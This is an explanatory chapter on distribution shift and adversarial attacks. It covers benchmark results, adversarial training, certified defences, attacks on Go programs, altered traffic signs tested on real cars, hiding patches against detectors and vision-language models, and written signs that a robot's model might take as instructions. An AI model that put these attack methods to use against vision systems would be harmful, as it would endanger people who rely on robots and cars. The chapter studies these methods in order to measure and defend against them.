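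Much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 came from how the team had matched the difficulty of the images. They used each image's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object. With a limited number of workers, a high share is partly luck, so some of the chosen images were harder than they seemed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. In their analysis, 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence that models are fragile than it first appeared, but it is still good evidence that a small difference in how people select images can change a score by several points.

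### Shifts from real applications

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice. The table shows six of them. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for animal species, where they combine missed and false identifications and count every species equally.

| Task | What differs in the shifted test | Familiar conditions | Shifted conditions |
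|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animal species in photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Counting wheat heads | New fields | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Completing computer code | New projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A model may score lower in a new place simply because the place is harder, so a lower score does not prove that the shift caused the drop. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and any model would find the heads harder to pick out there. For wheat and satellite images, the researchers therefore tested two models on images from the new conditions, one trained only on the old conditions and the other on a mixture of old and new. The models trained on the mixture scored higher, as the "familiar"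 column shows, so most of each gap came from the shift.

The table does not show how often shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large drops in accuracy and left out others where accuracy held up, including one on recognising objects in images taken from cars in different locations. They also tried three training methods designed to resist shift, which generally did no better than ordinary training, much as in the DomainBed experiments. The main exception was detecting toxic comments, where group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

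### When an old score predicts a new one

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found between accuracy on the old and new test sets is common. Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for it in more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). When they plotted accuracy on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2 fell almost exactly on a line, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. For 162 satellite-image models, R² was 0.984. Changing a model's size, settings or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

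With such a line, engineers who have tested a few models in a new place can predict how another model will do there from its score on an ordinary test. The line also implies that improving the ordinary score is worthwhile, even though the score in the new place stays lower.

A simple mathematical model shows how a line might arise. In the model, two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds, and a shift brings their centres closer together, to 0.7 times the original distance. With many input features, the stretched accuracy of any linear classifier shrinks by about the same factor, so 95% accuracy drops to about 87.5%, and 99% drops to about 95%.

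The linear relationship fails in some of the cases where a prediction would be most valuable. On the tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Adding random noise to one set of small photographs also weakened the relationship. R² was 0.44 with plain noise, but 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

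Models with better ordinary scores can even do worse than others after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when wrong labels in the training data combine with irrelevant features. The five pneumonia networks' scores in Indiana are tentative evidence that shortcuts can have the same effect.

Newer methods use unlabelled data to predict a model's accuracy after a shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares many of them and finds that they fail when a strong shortcut links groups to labels. When the researchers formed groups without such a link, the predictions ranked models reasonably well.

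The older test sets are still in use, and the gaps have not closed. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) lists results for CLIP, a model from 2021 that learned from captioned pictures. It scores 66.7% on ImageNet, 60.9% on ImageNetV2 and 46.1% on sketches of the same objects. Tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised the first two scores to 71.5% and 64.2%, but widened the gap between them from 5.9 to 7.3 points. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP does poorly on the WILDS animal and satellite images without further training and much better with it. *WildIng* (2026) describes a wildlife model designed to cope with new regions. On camera-trap photographs from a collection it had not trained on, the model identified 50% of animals correctly in one test set and 40% in the other. These models are weaker than the best of 2026, but they show that the same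 shifts remain difficult for models small enough to run on a camera or a small robot.

### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

Epic, an American maker of hospital records software, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Wong and colleagues published an independent test in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

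At the alert level the researchers studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The low rate of sepsis partly explains the 12% figure, as with the worn bearings, but not the low AUC, which does not depend on how common the disease is. AUC does depend on how a study defines sepsis and which hours of a stay it counts, so a shift between hospitals may not account for the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Whatever the cause of the gap, the local figure is the one that matters to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the alarm.

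### Drift, and shifts that a system causes

A system can also pass a local test and then get worse because of drift, a shift that builds up over time. Tamang and colleagues give the example of models that predict electricity demand from time of use, temperature and humidity, which fail as the climate changes and people adopt renewable energy. Solar panels, for instance, can reduce demand on the grid at noon on a hot day. This is a concept shift, because the same inputs now go with a different level of demand. The system's own hardware can also change over time. Hodge and colleagues mention sensor mountings that degrade and let a camera vibrate more.

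Engineers can notice a change in the inputs or in the alarm rate immediately. A pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so engineers will notice it only when they learn the right answers. That takes hours for electricity demand, but could take much longer for a bearing that should last two years. Retraining on recent data helps, although a short period gives few examples and a long period includes outdated examples.

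Some shifts happen because people act on a system's output. Suppose that 30% of patients with certain signs would develop sepsis, and that an alarm prompts doctors to treat them early, reducing the figure to 10%. A model retrained on the new records will learn that these signs carry a 10% risk, even though the risk is that low only because of the alarm. If the alarm threshold is 20%, the new model will not trigger an alarm, doctors will treat these patients later, and the rate will return to 30%.

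Decisions can also prevent people from collecting the evidence needed to correct them. As Cortes and colleagues note, lenders know whether the customers they accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those they rejected would have. A delivery robot that avoids every narrow path will never learn which ones it could have used. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because p(x) is zero for the rejected customers and the avoided paths. Engineers can supervise the robot while it tries a few of the paths it normally avoids. Withholding sepsis alarms at random would be much harder to justify, so hospitals should at least record which patients were treated because of an alarm.

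### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Many networks scale each internal signal by subtracting an average and dividing by the signal's spread, using values from training. One common form of adaptation recalculates both values from the latest batch of images. If darkness halves a signal in every image, it also halves the average and the spread, so the scaled signal is the same as it would have been in daylight.

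This works only if the batch contains a normal mixture of scenes. A robot waiting beside a crowd may record a hundred images in a row full of pedestrians. The signal for "pedestrian" is then high in all of them, and subtracting the average removes most of it. Larger and more varied batches reduce this risk, but a moving robot cannot wait to collect them.

Another form of adaptation makes the model more certain by lowering the entropy of its answers, −sum of p(y) × log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y. Entropy is high when the model is undecided and zero when it gives one answer a probability of 100%. Lowering it helps if the model's leading answer is usually right. TPT, a method of this kind for CLIP, makes altered copies of a picture, selects the copies CLIP is most sure about, and adjusts CLIP's text input until its combined answer for those copies is confident.

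According to *GRPO-TTA*, TPT raises CLIP's average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet from 57.2% to 60.8%. The gain is 7.0 points on photographs chosen because they are hard for standard models, but only 1.9 points on sketches. TPT also gains 2.3 points on ordinary ImageNet, so much of its benefit has little to do with shift, and the gap between ordinary and shifted pictures narrows only from 9.5 to 8.2 points.

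A low-entropy answer can still be wrong. If a model leans slightly towards "clear path" whenever it sees a pedestrian at night, adaptation can turn that weak mistake into a confident one. A robot that asks for help when its confidence is low will then stop asking. In the extreme case, a model that answers "clear path" to every image with 100% confidence has zero entropy, which meets the method's target but makes the robot useless. Errors can also build up when each adjustment starts from the previous one.

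TPT avoids that build-up by returning to the original model after every picture, but this means it carries nothing over from one night scene to the next. Engineers who want the model to keep what it learns can limit how much it changes from the original and regularly test it on a fixed set of labelled daylight images. These tests can show whether the model has become worse in daylight, but checking whether it has improved at night requires someone to label some night images.

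## How do adversarial attacks work, and do they work on real machines?

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration may be too small for a person to see or as plain as a sticker on a traffic sign. Unlike night and snow, which affect a delivery robot wherever it goes, an attacker can choose the exact scenes in which the robot's model is weakest.

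### Searching for the worst case

A model's high error rate, e(k), on one kind of scene k does little harm while that kind of scene is rare in use, so that its frequency, Q(k), is low. But an attacker who can stage such a scene whenever the robot comes past raises Q(k) to 1, and the model's overall error rate rises to e(k).

The attacker first has to find such a scene, which is easy with a computer. Suppose one in 100,000 tiny alterations to a street image makes the robot's model overlook a pedestrian. Dirt on the lens would almost never produce one of these alterations. But an attacker with a copy of the model can try a million alterations and expect to find about ten that work, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding none.

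Real attacks are far more efficient than this blind search. Training calculates how to adjust the model's numbers so that the error falls. An attack runs the same calculation on the input. It leaves the model alone and changes the pixels to increase the error:

attack: find the alteration δ in S that makes L(y, f(x + δ)) as large as possible

Here L is the loss and S is the set of alterations the attacker may use. Researchers usually let S contain every alteration that changes no pixel value by more than a small amount ε. A claim that a model resists attack applies only to a particular S, so a model that withstands faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone covers part of the scene with a sticker.

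Finding an adversarial example is easiest with full access to the model. Attackers without that access can build one for their own model and hope it transfers, meaning it also fools the target model.

### Why tiny changes add up

Researchers first thought neural networks were vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they were extremely complex. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the main cause is instead that networks behave too much like simple linear formulas.

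Suppose that a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, and that the total is the lead of "pedestrian" over "clear path". An attacker who moves every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the total by

ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. If m is 0.01 and each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, then the total moves by

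150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

With two labels, a lead of 3 gives 95% confidence in "pedestrian". Shifting that lead by 5.9 puts "clear path" ahead by 2.9, with almost 95% confidence, and nobody could see the difference between the two images.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In this example they would typically move the total by about 0.015, which is smaller by a factor of √n, or 388. A model can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still be easy to attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on randomly altered digits hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% and 90% for two kinds of noise. The attack's alterations were visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

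The linear account predicts the behaviour of simple models very well. Under attack, the error rate of one that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, the account is only an approximation. A ReLU network follows a single linear formula within each region of its inputs, so the account holds strictly only if an image and its altered copy lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. Many small effects can still add up across several regions, but the changes in formula between regions evidently play a part too.

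### Fragile features that really do predict the answer

The linear account explains how a small change can have a large effect, but it is less useful for explaining why the same altered image often fools models with different designs and training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the models have all learned the same real but fragile patterns in the data.

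"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a number that a model can calculate from an input. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each input. A pedestrian's outline is probably both useful and robust. A faint regularity in how a camera records clothing might be useful but not robust, because an invisible change could reverse it. Training rewards a model for using both kinds of feature.

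To test this, the researchers altered each training picture in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog marked "cat". The researchers trained a new network on only this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

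| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same wrong class for every picture of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because everything visible in those pictures pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The network could only have reached 43.7% by learning from the faint alterations, so they must carry information that also helps classify normal photographs.

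This also explains transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50 network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples, and later work has found another. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues distinguish attacks on fragile features from attacks on "adversarial bugs", which are quirks of one trained copy of a model (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026). They tested each adversarial example on four more copies that differed only in their random seed. If the other copies also changed their answers, the attack had probably altered a real feature.

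Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time after slight cropping, rotation or recolouring. Of the examples built to fool only one copy of the model, just 4% kept the false label, and about 86% went back to the correct one. Weak attacks relied more on bugs, and stronger ones mostly on features. Bugs should therefore worry robot makers less than features, because the angle between a robot's camera and a sign keeps changing and an attacker rarely has an exact copy of the robot's model.

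A 2026 repetition by Crawford and colleagues also weakens one of the original arguments. Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a model with some resistance to attack. In the repetition, the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features, and a model trained on them classified only 2.0% of images correctly under a standard attack, compared with 61.6% for a model trained directly against attacks.

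Two recent papers look for the cause inside the network. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), networks store more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with each other, and an attacker can disturb one feature through many unrelated ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds that the set of images a model confidently assigns to a class has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set of natural images people would assign to it, which gives an attacker many directions to try. Both explanations are compatible with the fragile-features explanation, and nobody has yet shown how much each contributes.

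### Training against the attacker

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the training program attacks every example before the model learns from it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as one problem inside another:

choose the model's numbers θ to minimise the average over examples of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

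The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. Group DRO, described earlier, has a similar form, but it minimizes the loss on the worst group of examples, while adversarial training minimizes it on the worst version of each example.

If a program could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss would prove that no alteration in S fools the model on those examples. In practice the program searches for the worst alteration and can miss it. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching about the same loss, which is good evidence, though not proof, that other methods using the same kind of information would not do much better. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the worst alterations, and a stronger attack may lower it. Their best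 model classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the scores of 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each set of images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | Largest change to a pixel value | Under attack | Without attack | Best undefended model, without attack |
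|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, an attacker can still overturn about a fifth of the answers that the most robust model normally gets right. The defence also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. The last column overstates this loss, because the best undefended models have different designs and some learned from far more data. Defended ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. The newest model in the ranking in July 2026 dated from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

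Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that a typical adversarial training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because the program has to run a ten-step attack first. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula to the results. Their best model, trained on 300 million artificial images, scored 74% on CIFAR-10 under attack. The formula predicts that with further scaling, this score would rise slowly and level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

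In a small trial, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images also levels off at about 90%. In the other 10%, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the apparent gap between models and people therefore comes from a fault in the test. The forecast extrapolates from 2024 methods far beyond the range of the experiments, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better training methods and network designs to help.

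A model that resists small deliberate changes may still fail on natural ones such as nightfall, and Wang and colleagues showed that attacks during training can even increase reliance on shortcuts. Giving a model more time to reason has not stopped attacks on images so far. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) cites tests of o1-v, an OpenAI model that could reason about images, in which such attacks still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of computing shown.

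### A guarantee within a radius

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against small changes to an image, however clever the attack. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the original image slightly, most of the noisy copies still look much as they did before, so the share of copies given each label can shift only a little.

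Suppose that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and that a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning label. Let r be the size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the worst case, the change reduces the winner's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

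The label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that

r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and 84% of the copies get the label "pedestrian", the radius is about 0.5, and if 99% do, it is about 1.16. If barely half do, the radius is close to zero, so the guarantee is useless.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest robustness guarantee that randomized smoothing allows. On ImageNet, the paper's model correctly classified 49% of images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At the time, no other method could give a useful guarantee on images of that size.

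The certificate is sound, but its radius of 0.5 is small. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over 150,528 pixel values can move each by only 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an image file. The certificate doesn't cover the change of 1/255 per value in the linear example, which has a size of about 1.5. It also doesn't cover a sticker that changes each value in a 50-by-50-pixel area by 0.3, because that change has a size of about 26.

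More noise enlarges the radius but hides details that the model needs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found such a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The model must also classify noisy images, which originally meant training it from scratch, although *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes ways to adapt an existing model instead. Each answer requires running the model many times, which a moving robot may not have time to do. The certificate is statistical because the program estimates p from a sample of copies. It guarantees only that the label will not change, so if the model mistakes a mobility scooter for a pedestrian in most of the noisy copies, smoothing certifies the wrong label.

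### Superhuman at Go and still beatable

The board game Go is a good test of whether adversarial attacks stop working as AI systems get better. Image models make many ordinary mistakes, but the best Go programs have played far above human level for years. The rules of Go also never change, and an attacker can only make legal moves.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacking program trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs easily beat the attacker. It won by exploiting a type of position that KataGo misjudges, in which a large group of stones forms a ring. KataGo rates the group as safe until it is too late to save it. The weakness also appeared in other leading programs, and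 human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Games between two strong copies probably almost never produce these rings, so the error had almost no effect on its training results or its rating. But the error becomes decisive when an opponent steers for a ring in every game. Ordinary measures of playing strength would not have revealed the error, because they average over the games that strong players tend to play.

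Two years later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* tested three defences against this weakness: a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the losing positions, another put through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a program built on a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples of it without learning to handle it in general.

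Three failed defences do not prove that no defence can work. The attackers also had a great advantage, because they could play as many practice games as they liked against a program that did not change. But Go favours the defender in most other ways. A delivery robot faces a much wider range of situations, and its average performance is much further from perfect.

### Altered signs and real cars

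An attacker can control every pixel of an image file, but an attack on a car has to work after printing, in changing light, and as the camera approaches from many distances and angles. Traffic signs are the usual target because anyone can print one, and because cars recognize them with cameras alone, so other sensors such as lidar cannot correct the mistake.

Researchers disagreed early on about whether such attacks would work. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023), one team reported in 2017 that altered stop signs did not fool standard object detectors, the models that find objects in a picture and draw a box around each. The team later fooled one of these detectors, but outside the laboratory it needed large changes that anyone could see.

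*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to report a successful attack on a commercial system. The team placed printed speed-limit signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove a production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h, without any knowledge of the model inside. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Most of the changes were in shades of grey that a driver might take for wear. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which the team counted as a success.

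The 40% figure applies only to a preselected group of signs. The team had produced about 1,500 candidates, tested them on a different model, and printed only a small selection of those that did best. It had expected fewer than 5% to work on the car. A patient attacker could select signs the same way, so the result shows that the attack is possible, but 40% is not the chance that any one altered sign will work. The test also involved only one car.

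Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide a sign from the car, prepared each with two different AI models, and tried them on every function the cars had for reading stop signs or 25 mph speed limit signs. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

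The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The attacks had an overall success rate of 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar models. The car that failed was easier to fool than the research models in those papers.

With only three runs, a sign that worked half the time would still have a one in eight chance of failing every time. The team also drove at only 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine. They estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all cars from five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

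### Cars that remember signs

The cars' memory may explain part of the difference between laboratory and road results. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still acted as if the sign were there. Once these cars recognise a sign, they keep it in memory until they pass the place where it stood.

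To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If it works with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Over ten moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall only 35% of the time, because it must work every time. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it a 65% chance overall. Successive camera images resemble each other, so real moments are not independent and the true effect is smaller. But when Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

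Differences between the models inside the cars must matter as well as memory, because the car that missed the stop signs has a memory for signs, and the one car without such a memory was never fooled. Memory that protects against a hidden sign should also make a false sign more dangerous, but the team did not test false signs on the cars.

The 2019 and 2024 results can be reconciled because Morgulis and colleagues searched for signs that would work on an unfamiliar system, while Wang and colleagues used attacks from the literature unchanged. Together, the results suggest that an attack copied from a paper will usually fail on a given car, but that someone prepared to test many candidates has a fair chance of finding one that works every time. Neither team measured how a car or its driver would have responded. The systems they tested report signs, and a misread sign leads to harm only if the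 driver or the car acts on it.

### Detectors and vision-language models

Many robots are starting to use vision-language models, which answer an instruction such as "locate the person" with the position of a box. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared five small vision-language models with six object detectors. For each model, they computed a square patch designed to hide its wearer and placed it on the person's body in photographs. They first covered the same area with a plain grey square and kept only the images in which the model still found the person, so the failures come from the patch's pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

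The detectors failed on 18.2% to 78.3% of the images and the vision-language models on 9.2% to 57.7%. The ranges overlap so much that the individual model matters more than its type. The table shows some of the results, including a test on street scenes filmed from a car, which the patches had not been designed for. A failure without a box means the model reported no people. In all other failures, it drew a box in the wrong place.

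| Model | Type | Failures, everyday photographs | Of which no box | Failures, street scenes | Of which no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Detector | 63.6% | 49.4% | 62.1% | 8.8% |
| YOLO-World | Detector | 18.2% | 15.6% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
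| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2% | 0.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

How a model fails depends largely on how it formats its answers. InternVL3-2B begins its answer with a marker that introduces a box, and the attack made that marker less likely, so usually no box appeared. Qwen3-VL-2B writes the coordinates as ordinary text and produced a box for every image, sometimes in empty space and sometimes around the patch. In street scenes, InternVL3-2B failed less often, but most of its failures were misplaced boxes rather than missing ones.

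Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because a misplaced box looks like a correct answer. This is true for a robot following a particular person, which would detect that the person had disappeared. But a robot checking whether the path is clear gets no warning from a missing box, since "no box" is also the correct answer for an empty pavement.

The low failure rates should be read with caution. The attack tried to stop the model from writing a box, which works poorly on a model that always writes one, and a different attack might do better. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest rate, but its failures under the same patch rose from 9.2% to 42.7% when the researchers asked it to "identify" the person instead of "locate" them. Results also depend on how accurate a box has to be. Liang and colleagues accepted a box if its overlap with the correct one was at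 least half of the total area the two covered. When they required 90%, Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%.

These figures are weak evidence of how often an attack would work on the street, because the researchers had full access to each model and added the patches to the images by computer. They never printed a patch or photographed a person wearing one. The tests on commercial cars suggest that attacks would succeed much less often against a robot whose model the attacker has never seen. The comparison is more useful as a warning to engineers who expect that replacing a detector with a vision-language model will improve security by itself.

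### Misleading text

Models that can read can also be misled by words in an image. Liang and colleagues mention earlier work in which models like CLIP sometimes labelled an object according to words written on it. The patches they computed for vision-language models also contained shapes that resembled text. A robot that uses the same model to process images and verbal instructions might treat the words on a sign as a fact about the object it hangs on, or even as part of its instructions.

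An attacker can write such a notice without a computer search or any knowledge of the model. The notice is also plainly visible, so it falls outside the small changes that adversarial training and randomised smoothing are designed to handle. It need not come from an attacker, because streets and warehouses contain a lot of writing that was not meant for robots.

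## Do larger, more general models still fail in these ways?

Many of the models described so far learned one job from one collection of data. The leading models of 2026 learned from a large part of the public web, and people can ask them about almost any picture or text. This suggests a simple remedy for distribution shift, which is to widen the training distribution P until it covers the deployment distribution Q. If the training data already contain snow, mobility scooters and baby goats, little on the pavement will be new. Broader training data has worked better than many special training methods, but it has limits.

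### What CLIP showed in 2021

A model may do well after a shift only because it is good at everything. *Accuracy on the Line* found that ordinary accuracy often predicts accuracy after a shift, so researchers subtract the prediction. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced the result as effective robustness. If β(a) is the shifted accuracy that earlier models' results predict for a model with ordinary accuracy a, then

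effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − β(ordinary accuracy).

A model can score very well on both tests and still have an effective robustness of zero. For years, most models had an effective robustness of zero, including those trained to resist distribution shift.

CLIP was the first widely known exception. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, a second does the same for text, and training makes each picture's list similar to its caption's. To classify a picture, a program compares its list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so CLIP needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

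For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found the line β(a) = 1.11 × a − 20.2%, where a is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and β(a) is its predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. CLIP scores 66.7% on ImageNet, so its predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 is about 53.8%. It actually scores 60.9%, so its effective robustness is about 7 points. Tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises both scores but lowers its effective robustness to 5 points. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a larger loss of robustness. Adapting CLIP to all of ImageNet's labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but removed almost all of its advantage under shift.

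### Variety rather than size

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the loss function.

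Dataset size alone does not explain CLIP's robustness, because more data of the same kind moves a model along the line but not off it. To test whether captions explain it, researchers recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the captions and another on the ordinary labels of the same photographs. Both fell roughly on the line of earlier ImageNet models, so captions by themselves added no robustness. On 15 million web pictures, a method with no language model did about as well as CLIP's method. The main cause of CLIP's robustness was its more varied mix of training pictures. Captions helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI use varied pictures that nobody had labelled.

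### What counts as unseen?

Training on varied data could help a model learn features that carry over to new kinds of picture, or the data might simply include those kinds already. CLIP, for example, scored well on sketches, but its training images came from the web and probably included many sketches.

OpenAI checked for copies of test pictures in CLIP's training data. The median overlap across 35 test sets was 2.2%, and the copies rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. But training data can include millions of sketches without including the ones in the test. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed sketches, paintings and other drawings altogether. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, trained classifiers to pick out photographs, and built a collection of 57 million photographs. They then trained CLIP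 models on this collection and on others of the same size.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million drawings | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Most of CLIP's skill with drawings came from having seen drawings. Some carried over from photographs, since 17.8% is far better than guessing. The researchers could run this test only because they had the training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

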